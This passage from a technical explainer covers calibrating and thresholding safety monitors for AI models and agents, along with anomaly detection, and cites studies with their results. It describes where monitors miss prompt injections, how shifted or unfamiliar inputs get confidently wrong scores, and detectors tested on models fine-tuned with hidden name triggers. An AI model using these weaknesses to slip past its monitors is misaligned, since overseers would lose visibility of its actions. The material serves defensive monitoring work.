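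odds of harm = (A / B) × (base rate / (1 − base rate))

If A and B are the same in both settings, only the second factor changes, so:

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

If a score of 0.9 is calibrated on a test set where half the items are harmful, the old odds are 9 to 1 and the old base odds are 1 to 1. On a service where one item in 10,000 is harmful, the new base odds are 1 to 9,999, so the new odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

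Some developers give rare categories extra weight in training, and the same arithmetic corrects for this. If harmful examples counted eight times as much as harmless ones, the operator divides the monitor's predicted odds of harm by eight.

The calculation assumes that each class looks the same in both settings, a condition called label shift. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of diagnosing a disease from its symptoms in places where the disease is more or less common but causes the same symptoms.

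This assumption is doubtful for monitors. Test sets often contain harmless prompts that look dangerous, while most real traffic is ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or spreadsheet help. Suppose 9% of harmful items and 1% of harmless test items score about 0.9, but only 0.01% of harmless items in real traffic do. A / B is then 900 instead of 9, and the chance of harm is about 8% instead of 0.09%. Real attacks may also differ from test attacks. If they tend to score lower, the estimated chance of harm at a score of 0.9 will be too high rather than too low.

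An operator with some labelled traffic can test the label shift assumption by comparing AUROC in the two settings. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) shows that AUROC stays the same under label shift, so a clear difference rules out label shift. Equal values don't prove the assumption holds.

The scores also have to be well calibrated before the correction. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction leaves an error in log-odds unchanged. Suppose a monitor gives 0.99 to items that are harmful 90% of the time on the test set. Its odds are 11 times too high, and they are still 11 times too high after the correction, so the corrected score could be about 1% when it should be 0.09%.

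On this service, a corrected score of 50% requires an original score of 0.9999. Few test sets are large enough to show whether a monitor is calibrated at that level. Some monitors can't output 0.9999, including Jev, whose highest score below 1 is 0.99.

The operator also needs the new base rate. They can estimate it from unlabelled items, as in the 2019 study of label shift, by finding the base rate that makes the observed scores most likely. This method requires calibrated scores too, and it is hard to use when harm is very rare. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, a slight error in the scores of harmless items can easily affect the estimate more than the harmful items do. A labelled random sample avoids this problem but has to be very large.

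### What rescaling cannot fix

Suppose an attack scores 0.02 and 5% of harmless items score higher. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack will also flag at least those 5%. Temperature scaling may turn 0.02 into 0.2, but it keeps the scores in the same order, so the same harmless items still score above the attack. Shen proves that applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the available trade-offs between missed attacks and false alarms unchanged. An operator who chooses the threshold from labelled data would make the same decisions with or without the correction.

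Platt scaling preserves the order of a monitor's scores only if its slope is positive. On the S-Labs injection set, where Span-01 ranked attacks below harmless prompts, the fitted slope would probably be negative. This would reverse the ranking and raise AUROC from 0.288 to 0.712. But Span-01's scores most likely measured something other than whether a prompt was an attack, so the reversal may not hold on other data.

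Correcting a model's scores can change little in practice. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tested a gate that decides which cases a simple model can safely take over from a complex one. In one setting, averaged over 35 datasets, temperature scaling cut the gate's expected calibration error from 0.184 to 0.071, but the share of cases passed to the simple model fell slightly, from 44.6% to 42.1%. The paper concludes that raising this share substantially would require a stronger gate.

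### Training for calibration

Developers can also build calibration into training, which changes the monitor's weights and can improve its ranking of cases as well. *UniGuard*, published in October 2026, presented each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including a user's prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions, and fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B to give consistent answers across them.

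One part of the training loss compares the guard's confidence c in one version of a case with r, the average probability it gives the correct label in other versions that have the same label:

calibration loss = 0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

The loss is zero when c and r differ by at most 0.05. Beyond that, it is twice as large for overconfidence as for underconfidence. For example, the loss is 0.008 when c is 0.95 and r is 0.70, and 0.004 when the two values are swapped. The researchers chose this asymmetry because an overconfident guard can let harm through, while an underconfident one only sends more cases for review.

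The asymmetry also means this loss alone doesn't reward accurate confidence. Suppose the guard can't distinguish two equally common kinds of case, one with r = 0.5 and the other with r = 1. The loss is lowest at a confidence of about 0.68, below the average r of 0.75. And r comes from the guard's own probabilities, not from observed frequencies.

Even so, the calibration loss had a large effect on unfamiliar formats. The researchers tested the guard on agent records and on two sets with written policies that it had not seen in training. They also used three methods to correct the scores of a version trained without the loss. One method, Thermometer, trains a second model to predict a suitable temperature.

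| ECE | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No calibration loss | 0.264 | 0.381 | 0.254 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.224 | 0.207 | 0.123 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.176 | 0.186 | 0.098 |
| Thermometer | 0.091 | 0.126 | 0.090 |
| Calibration loss | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.059 |

Thermometer came fairly close to UniGuard, so some of UniGuard's advantage over standard temperature scaling may come from adapting the correction to each input. On ordinary prompts and responses, UniGuard's ECE was almost the same as the original Qwen3Guard's.

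The researchers also tested whether better calibration helps decide which cases to refer to a person or a stronger model. They chose a confidence threshold on a development set so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases itself, then used that threshold on the three test sets. The table shows the share of cases the guard decided and its F1 on those cases.

| | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
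|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decided without calibration loss | 34.1% | 41.9% | 40.7% |
| F1 on those cases | 0.875 | 0.799 | 0.854 |
| Decided with calibration loss | 73.3% | 78.4% | 75.9% |
| F1 on those cases | 0.750 | 0.672 | 0.823 |

With the calibration loss, the guard referred 22% to 27% of cases, close to the planned maximum of 20%. Without it, the guard referred 58% to 66%, which could overwhelm a review team.

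But the guard trained without the loss was more accurate on the cases it did decide, probably because it kept only the easiest. The test doesn't compare the guards at the same referral rate, so it can't show which is better at choosing the cases to refer. An operator could also set the referral rate without retraining or labels by lowering the threshold until the guard decides 80% of the new traffic.

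## Choosing an alarm threshold that keeps false alarms and misses within a limit

A threshold that sends a fixed share of traffic to reviewers controls their workload but not the number of mistakes. An operator who wants to limit mistakes, for example by allowing false alarms on at most 5% of harmless tasks, can use labelled items to find a threshold that meets the limit with a known probability. This requires only the order of the scores, so it works even when the scores are poor estimates of probability.

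### What counts as one alarm

An AI agent may take many steps to finish a task, and a monitor may score every step. A single score above the threshold interrupts the task. Each interrupted task burdens the operator, so the relevant false alarm rate is the share of harmless tasks with at least one alarm.

That share can be much higher than the false-alarm rate per step, as Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows. Suppose each step of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the other steps. One step passes quietly with probability 0.95, and all ten steps of a task do so with probability 0.95^10, or 0.599. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore:

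1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.95^10 = 0.401

A 5% rate per step becomes 40.1% per task. With 20 steps it is 64.2%.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. The rate per task could be as low as 5%, if the same few tasks look suspicious at every step, or as high as 50%, if no two alarms fall in the same task. The operator can't work out where in that range the monitor lies from the rate per step alone, however many steps they test.

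The simplest solution is to score each task by its highest-scoring step, then choose the threshold from these task scores. This accounts for any dependence between steps. The calibration tasks should be about as long as real ones, because a longer task has more chances of a high score.

### Certifying a limit on false alarms

Choosing the threshold at which 5% of the harmless calibration tasks raise an alarm does not reliably keep the true false-alarm rate below 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets with 1,000 items each. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate below 5%, because the false-alarm rate in a sample is about as likely to be below the true rate as above it.

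Tong and colleagues instead choose a threshold by its rank among the harmless scores. Suppose exactly 5% of all harmless tasks score above c. Any threshold below c breaks the limit, but the operator doesn't know c. The operator draws n harmless tasks at random and sets the threshold at their highest score. This threshold is below c only if all n tasks scored below c, which has probability 0.95^n.

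For a general limit α, the operator wants the chance of a bad threshold to be at most δ:

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the minimum sample:

n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

With δ = 0.05, the operator has 95% assurance that the threshold meets the limit. This requires at least 59 independent harmless tasks for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Some fields may not have even 59 examples. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives a medical example with only 31 cases of the disease.

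A threshold based on the minimum sample is usually stricter than it needs to be. On average, only one in 60 harmless tasks scores above the highest of 59 others, a false-alarm rate of 1.7% instead of the permitted 5%. The monitor misses more attacks as a result. With a larger sample, the operator can use a lower-ranked score. The r-th highest score is below c only if fewer than r of the n tasks score above c, so:

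chance of a bad threshold = Σ from j = 0 to r − 1 of C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n−j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tasks from n. In Gao's tests, a 5% limit allowed a threshold at the second-highest score with 100 harmless cases and at the 12th-highest with 372. These thresholds left 1% of the smaller calibration sample and 3% of the larger one above them, so the extra data reduced the safety margin below the 5% limit.

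Harmless tasks are easy to find when harm is rare. If one task in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 2,995 contains 0.3 harmful tasks on average. Labellers can concentrate on the highest-scoring tasks in the sample, because a wrong label on a lower-scoring task hardly affects the threshold. But the sample has to come from all traffic. If an operator uses only tasks that the monitor has already cleared, the harmless tasks with high scores will be missing and the threshold will be too low.

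### A weaker guarantee that needs fewer items

Conformal methods keep the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. If k of the n harmless calibration items score above a threshold, the operator can use it when:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

This works because a new harmless item is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The minimum sample falls to 19 items for a 5% limit, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

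The operator gives up a lot of assurance in return. With 100 harmless calibration items and a 5% limit, the rule allows four of them above the threshold, compared with one under the 95% guarantee. The true false-alarm rate then averages just under 5% across possible calibration sets, but it exceeds 5% for about 44% of them. An operator who will calibrate once and use the threshold for months probably wants the 95% guarantee.

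*ConformalGuard* applies the weaker rule to phishing detection, using 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and a 1% limit. The table compares its threshold with one tuned on a separate validation set.

| Monitor | False-alarm rate, tuned | Phishing and spam caught, tuned | False-alarm rate, conformal | Phishing and spam caught, conformal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
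| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

GPT-4o lost so much because it returned only ten distinct scores. The nearest usable threshold was far stricter than the limit required, and the next one down would have exceeded the limit. Averaging the scores from three runs with some randomness gave 105 distinct scores, and the monitor then caught 73.2% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

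The comparison probably makes the conformal rule look better than it is. The validation set had about 1,700 legitimate emails, so chance can't explain why Claude's tuned threshold gave a false-alarm rate of 4.0% instead of 1%. Tied scores may explain it, if the tuned rule flagged every email at the threshold as well as those above it. An operator using an ordinary threshold could avoid this by flagging only scores strictly above it.

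### Stopping an answer before it is finished

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply the same rule while a model is still writing. Their system, CRC Monitor (CRC stands for "conformal risk control"), uses a second model to score the text so far at each step. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the estimated probability that the text is safe falls below a fixed threshold, so the operator can stop the answer early.

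The false-alarm rate here is the share of safe answers that raise an alarm at any step. The operator picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies the conformal rule. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that meets the limit with a chosen probability, as the rank method does.

*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* compares both versions with e-valuator, a more complex monitor that learns how scores develop over a whole answer and adds up the evidence from each step. The tests covered mathematics solutions by two models, single exchanges from the FineHarm dataset, and longer conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model. The paper gives approximate results for a 20% false-alarm limit. The last two columns show how much of the text the model had written, on average, when the monitor correctly raised an alarm.

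| Text | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by e-valuator | Alarm point, CRC Monitor | Alarm point, e-valuator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

CRC Monitor kept false alarms within the limit in these tests and needs much less computation than e-valuator, but it caught far fewer of the harmful conversations. Its alarms came earlier on average, but this may not mean it detects harm faster, because the average covers only the conversations it caught, which may have been the most obvious ones.

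The difference between the last two rows probably comes more from the scores than from the threshold. The FineHarm scores came from a small model fine-tuned on that dataset to judge unfinished text, while the conversation scores came from the original Llama Guard, which had no such training. In another test, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics scorer with the probabilities the writing model gave its own words, which required no extra computation. With a false-alarm rate near 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%.

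An operator can limit misses in the same way by calibrating on harmful items instead of harmless ones. The rule then gives the least sensitive threshold that keeps misses within the limit, without limiting false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues found that this method controlled misses on the mathematics problems but caused many false alarms when the limit was strict.

There may be no threshold that meets both limits. For example, false alarms might stay within their limit only at thresholds of 0.7 or above, and misses only at 0.4 or below. More calibration data is unlikely to close such a wide gap, so the operator needs a monitor that ranks items better, or a stronger reviewer for items that score between 0.4 and 0.7.

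### Limiting the harmful share of what passes

Messoudi and Mansar limit a different risk, the share of harmful items among those the monitor passes. They consider a fully automated service that blocks anything it isn't sure about. Such a service should pass as many items as it can while keeping harmful items to at most, say, 5% of those it passes.

They use Learn Then Test, a general method from *Learn then Test* (2021) for choosing a setting that keeps a risk within a limit. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the guarantee holds regardless of how good the underlying model is. However, a poor model may have no usable setting.

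For each candidate threshold, the operator counts the calibration items that pass, N, and the harmful ones among them, K. They then calculate how likely it would be to see K or fewer harmful items if the true share were exactly at the limit α:

p = Σ from k = 0 to K of C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k)

The operator certifies the threshold if p, the probability of seeing so few harmful items among those passed when the true rate equals the limit, is at most δ. Suppose the limit is 5% and δ, the accepted chance of wrongly certifying, is 10%. If 40 items pass and none is harmful, p is 0.95^40, or 0.129, which is too high. With 45 items, p is 0.099, so the threshold qualifies. If one of the passed items is harmful, the operator needs 77 passed items to certify the threshold.

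Testing many thresholds raises the chance that one that breaks the limit will pass by luck. Dividing the 10% among the tests guards against this, but with 100 thresholds each test would get only 0.1%, and the minimum number of passed items would rise from 45 to 135. Learn Then Test avoids this increase by testing the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, usually starting with the strictest, and stopping at the first failure. The procedure can certify a threshold that breaks the limit only if the earliest such threshold in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

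Basu (*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, 2026) measured the benefit on a system that answers routine requests from stored responses. With a 10% limit on wrong answers, the system could handle 94.0% of requests using a fixed order, compared with 73.8% when dividing the allowance.

### How this risk depends on calibration

Messoudi and Mansar also prove an identity that connects the harmful share to calibration:

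harmful share of passed items = average score of passed items + average of (true frequency − score) among passed items

The true frequency is the share of items with a given score that are harmful. If the monitor is perfectly calibrated, the last term is zero. The share of passed items that are harmful is then below the threshold, because every passed item scores below it. An operator who wants to keep that share under 5% could set the threshold at 0.05.

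If the scores are too low, the last term is positive and the share can exceed the limit. A low ECE for the whole test set doesn't rule this out, because ECE includes flagged items and ignores the direction of the errors. Suppose the average gap between score and frequency is 0.05 over all items, and 40% of items pass. If the whole gap comes from passed items whose scores are too low, their harmful share is 12.5 percentage points higher than their average score.

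### How often simple thresholds break the limit

Messoudi and Mansar compared three rules on 47 pairs of monitor and dataset, including some for ranking documents, with limits from 5% to 50%. The first rule treats the scores as probabilities and sets the threshold equal to the limit. The second picks the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those that met the limit on the calibration set. The third is Learn Then Test. The table counts only cases where a rule gave a threshold and at least one test item passed. Excess is the number of percentage points above the limit, or zero if the threshold met it.

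| Rule | Cases counted, of 282 | Exceeded the limit | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Threshold equal to the limit | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 | 73.3 |
| Observed share within the limit | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The simple rules exceeded the limit in about half of the cases. The observed-share rule exceeded it slightly more often but by a much smaller amount, as one would expect from a rule with no safety margin.

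Learn Then Test's 7.8% is low partly because it certified no threshold in 129 of the 282 cases, which were probably the hardest ones. Across all 282 cases, it exceeded the limit in 4.3%, compared with 37% to 38% for the other rules. With a 5% limit, it certified a threshold for only ten of the 47 pairs. For the other 37, a service that followed the method strictly would have to block everything.

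The next table shows the cost on WildGuardMix with a 5% limit, for the four monitors that got a certified threshold.

| Monitor | Harmless prompts passed, observed share | Harmful share of passed, observed share | Harmless prompts passed, Learn Then Test | Harmful share of passed, Learn Then Test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev | 83.3% | 6.6% | 77.8% | 4.4% |
| Logistic regression | 70.6% | 5.1% | 63.0% | 3.2% |
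| Kev, fine-tuned | 64.3% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 72.9% | 6.2% | 42.7% | 3.3% |

Certified thresholds blocked an additional 4% to 8% of harmless prompts for three of the monitors and an additional 30% for Qwen3Guard. On Aegis, no monitor had a certified threshold at this limit.

Learn Then Test can be less strict than taking the scores at face value. With a 15% limit on WildGuardMix, Jev passed 68.7% of harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.15, and only 3.3% of everything it passed was harmful. With the threshold from Learn Then Test, it passed 96.8% of harmless prompts, and 12.8% of everything it passed was harmful. Improving the monitor also helps, as fine-tuning Kev raised the number of cases with a certified threshold from 13 to 31 out of 36.

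These limits make sense only because about half of the test items are harmful. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that passes everything meets a 5% limit, because only 0.01% of the items it passes are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the attacks lowers that share to about 0.001%. To certify that figure with a 10% chance of error, the operator would need about 230,000 labelled items that passed, with no harmful ones among them. A limit on the miss rate is more practical. If a monitor catches all 29 attacks in a random sample, the operator has 95% assurance that it misses at most 10% of attacks like those.

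### Good rankings with poor alarms

A certified threshold limits one kind of error but doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches many of the target cases. Gao tested activation probes in four settings, with thresholds certified at 95% assurance. The table gives results for monitors that combine a probe with features of the visible text. Each pair of percentages is the false-alarm rate followed by the share of target cases caught.

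| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Harmless calibration units | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 69 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| Refusals by the watched model | 0.935 | 372 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| Prompt injections that an agent will obey | 0.799 | 100 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| Browser tasks that will fail | 0.871 | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

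The browser test had too few calibration units to set any threshold, since even a 10% limit needs 29. As a result, the monitor raised no alarms, which Gao treats as a failure to calibrate, not as a false-alarm rate of zero.

In the prompt-injection test, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B attempted each case ten times, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the limit. One probe that averaged the activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. But at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit, it detected none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt.

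A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss every attack under a strict false-alarm limit, because AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, while the threshold that meets the limit depends only on the highest harmless scores. Suppose 5% of harmless items score above every attack and the other 95% score below every attack. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold with a false-alarm rate below 5% misses every attack.

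The right threshold also depends on the number of attempts per case. At the 5% limit, a monitor that used only the visible text caught five of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt per case, but two of 38 with ten attempts. The highest of several harmless scores tends to be higher than a single one, so the threshold has to rise. A threshold calibrated on single attempts may therefore be too low for an agent that retries.

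When the threshold was set to keep false alarms within 10%, the main probe raised them on 18.7% of the cases with a safe attempt, and the text-based and combined monitors did so on 20.0%. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the probe would have a false-alarm rate that high only 0.17% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two sets had different user tasks, which seems to have been enough to break the guarantee.

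This is a small test of one agent and one kind of attack, and its 38 unsafe cases were fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. Detecting none of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, which would still be very poor.

A monitor with a higher AUROC can perform worse at a given false-alarm limit. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe specifically to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught more refusals (81.1% compared with 77.8%) with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% limit made detection worse. Developers should therefore compare monitors at the limit they intend to use.

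### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees require a fixed monitor and calibration items that resemble the ones it will score in use. The 95% guarantees also require independent items, so ten attempts at one task don't count as ten independent items. After any update to the monitor, including compression, the operator needs to score the calibration items again and choose a new threshold.

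*ConformalGuard* gives a limit on how much harm a distribution shift can do to its guarantee:

false-alarm rate ≤ α + ε

Here ε is the total variation distance, from 0 to 1, between the distributions of harmless items in calibration and in use. With an ε of 0.03, the false alarm rate under a 1% limit could reach 4% in the worst case. A shift too small to matter for a 20% limit can therefore multiply the false alarms under a 1% limit.

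*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a stricter alarm threshold for monitors that compare an AI agent's replies with other text. The threshold raised no alarms on 192 legitimate calibration replies. If those replies were independent and typical of the test replies, the false-alarm rate would be below 1.6% with 95% confidence. But when the request templates and source formats changed, the monitor flagged 7.8% of legitimate replies from one watched model and 35.9% from another. The stricter threshold had also cut detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

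*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) finds that fixed thresholds for monitoring agents' tool calls exceed their limit by a larger margin as the shift grows. It recommends estimating the shift from recent records and recalibrating before the shift is large enough to make the threshold fail. Each new threshold, however, has another 5% chance of being bad, so an operator who recalibrates every month with fresh data has a 46% chance of at least one bad threshold in a year.

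*Conformal Thinking* (2026) observes that distribution shift tends to break all guarantees of this kind. Attackers have every reason to send attacks that don't resemble the calibration set, which can break a limit on misses. Changing their attacks can't break a limit on false alarms, because that limit depends only on harmless traffic.

A limit that holds across all traffic can also be exceeded in parts of it. In Gao's prompt-injection test, the text-based monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% at the 5% limit, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. An operator who wants the limit to hold for each app, language or customer needs a separate calibration set for each, with at least 59 harmless tasks per set for a 5% limit.

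## Detecting inputs the monitor does not understand

A certified threshold loses its guarantee when traffic stops resembling the calibration set. An operator therefore also needs a way to detect individual inputs unlike anything in the monitor's training data, because its scores for them may mean very little.

### High confidence far from the training data

Distrusting any item that the monitor scores near 0.5 would flag many familiar items and could miss unfamiliar ones. Such scores mostly mark items near the boundary between the two labels, including familiar ones such as chemistry questions that labellers themselves disagree about. An unfamiliar item can be far from that boundary and so get a confident score.

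A linear probe can be much more confident about an input unlike any in its training data than about any training item. Suppose its risk score is 1 / (1 + e^(−2a)), where a is a feature of the activations, and a was between −2 and 2 for every training item, which gives scores from 0.018 to 0.982. A new input with a = −10 gets a risk score of about 0.000000002. A feature that the probe ignores because it didn't help in training could be a hundred times its usual size without changing the score.

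Larger monitors aren't linear, but most also use a softmax or logistic function to turn logits into a score, so an unfamiliar input that produces a large gap between the logits gets a confident score. The injection detectors that Biswas tested gave most of the attacks they missed scores near zero, which indicate high confidence that the input is safe, so a check for low confidence would have missed those attacks too.

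### Unfamiliar inputs and harmful inputs

An anomaly score measures how much an input differs from the reference data, not whether it is harmful. An anomaly detector on a bank's chatbot would probably flag a harmless message from the first customer to write in Welsh, and let through a fraudster's request worded like thousands of ordinary ones.

Harm is rare, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would usually flag far more harmless items than harmful ones. A flag is a reason to distrust the monitor's score for that item, but it is only weak evidence about whether the item is harmful.

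### Four anomaly scores

Each of these scores starts from a list of numbers that represents the input, such as an embedding or the watched model's activations.

**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an input x is from the average of the reference data, relative to how the reference data vary:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here μ is the mean of the reference data and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With two features a and b, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

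D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose a is a prompt's length and b is its number of distinct words, both measured in standard deviations from the mean, with a correlation of 0.9. A long prompt with many distinct words, at (2, 2), has a distance of 2.1. A long prompt with very few distinct words, at (2, −2), is equally far from the mean in a straight line, but it has a distance of 8.9 because long prompts rarely have so few distinct words. If the reference data follow a normal distribution, 5% of them have a distance above 2.45, so a threshold there would flag only the repetitive prompt.

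The developer needs a lot of reference data, because the covariance matrix for a model with 4,096 activations per token has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With fewer than 4,096 reference items, the matrix has no inverse, and the developer has to simplify it or first reduce the number of activations.

**Nearest-neighbour distance** is the distance from the input to its closest reference item. Using the fifth or tenth closest instead prevents one stray item from making a whole region look familiar. This method works better than Mahalanobis distance when the reference data form separate groups. Suppose English prose is clustered around (−5, 0) and Python code around (5, 0). An input at (0, 0) is at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, but its nearest neighbour is about five units away. The operator has to store reference items that cover every ordinary kind of traffic. A refinement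 called the local outlier factor compares the spacing around the input with the spacing around its neighbours, because a gap of one unit is unusual where reference items are 0.1 apart but ordinary where they are two apart.

**Energy** comes from the monitor's logits. For a guard model with logits u for "unsafe" and v for "safe", it is:

E = −log( e^u + e^v )

The risk score depends only on the gap between the logits, while energy also depends on their level. Logits of 5 and 10 give a risk score of 0.007, and so do −3 and 2, but their energies are −10.0 and −2.0. Higher energy is meant to indicate a less familiar input. The calculation needs no reference data, which makes energy the easiest of the four to use. Its basis is weak for guards, though, because the usual training loss depends only on the gap and so doesn't push the level for familiar items towards any particular value. Energy can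 also fail on the same inputs that produce false confidence. If the linear probe above had two logits, a and −a, its unfamiliar input at a = −10 would have a lower energy than any training item and so look more familiar.

**Reconstruction error** uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and rebuild it. If the network learned only from familiar items, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Suppose it compresses the two prompt features to their average and uses that number for both. It rebuilds (2, 2) perfectly but turns (2, −2) into (0, 0), an error of 2.8. It also rebuilds (20, 20) perfectly, although no normal prompt is that long. An extreme input that follows the usual pattern can therefore go undetected. Training an autoencoder usually takes a large set of familiar items.

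For all four scores, the operator sets the threshold on familiar items that were not used to fit the score. Items used for fitting look too familiar. In a nearest-neighbour store, for example, each one is its own closest neighbour, at a distance of zero. To flag 5% of familiar traffic, the operator can set the threshold with the same rank-based rules that limit false alarms.

### Unusual processing instead of unusual input

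A watched model can also handle an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to detect this by checking whether the model reached its output by its normal internal process. Paul Christiano introduced the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

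Christiano's example is a model that predicts the images from security cameras watching a diamond in a vault. Normally the cameras keep showing the diamond because it is still there. If a robber swaps it for a good fake, the model may predict the same images for a different reason. Someone who sees only the predicted images can't tell the two cases apart, but the model's internal computation might differ between them.

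Roughly, the proposal takes a number f(x) that describes the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that a diamond is visible, and compares its value on a new input with its average on trusted inputs. It then estimates how much of the difference comes from the reasons that explain the variation among trusted inputs. Whether an input is an outlier does not determine whether the model processes it normally.

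ARC had no definition of an "explanation" precise enough to make this calculation possible. Most experiments have instead applied ordinary anomaly scores to the model's internal features. Christiano suggested testing detectors on backdoored models, which developers train to behave differently when a hidden trigger appears. Researchers can then check a detector's results because they know which outputs came from the abnormal process.

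### Results on "quirky" models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested many such detectors on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names like Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 names like Bob. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds. A detector succeeded if it gave higher anomaly scores to the Bob-like prompts.

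An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. With more names, a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

The researchers extracted several kinds of features:

- the activations themselves
- activations that a sparse autoencoder had translated into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once
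- attribution features, which estimate how much the model's yes/no answer would change if parts of its computation took different values, such as their averages
- a probe's accuracy at predicting the model's answers, and how much changes inside the model would reduce it
- the amount by which the answer shifted when they reworded the prompt

They scored these features with rules such as Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor, and a count of autoencoder features that had never been active on trusted data. On Mistral, probe-based features with the local outlier factor had the best average AUROC across tasks, at 0.852. Mahalanobis distance on activations reached 0.816, and rewording was no better than chance at 0.506. On Llama, activations with the local outlier factor did best, at 0.762.

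Those detectors were given only trusted data in advance. Another rule also used the unlabelled test data to find directions in which the test data varied more than the trusted data. It raised the average to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, but it requires a batch of traffic that already contains anomalies, so it is less useful for catching the first anomaly.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the average AUROC over all detectors, then the best.

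| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.864 to 0.962 | 0.976 to 1.000 | 0.890 to 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| City hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Sentence inference | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

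Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Some of the low scores were due to the experimental setup rather than the detectors. Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere, inference and science test questions, so there was no abnormal process to find. The distribution of answers to the science questions also shifted severely, from over 99% "true" on the easy questions to over 99% "false" on the hard ones. But the detectors also did poorly on populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn the faulty rules.

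Some of the high scores are doubtful too. The detectors averaged 0.878 for Mistral on modular addition, even though Mistral barely learned the faulty rule for that task. Its answers hardly depended on the names, so the detectors were probably responding to how the model represented the names.

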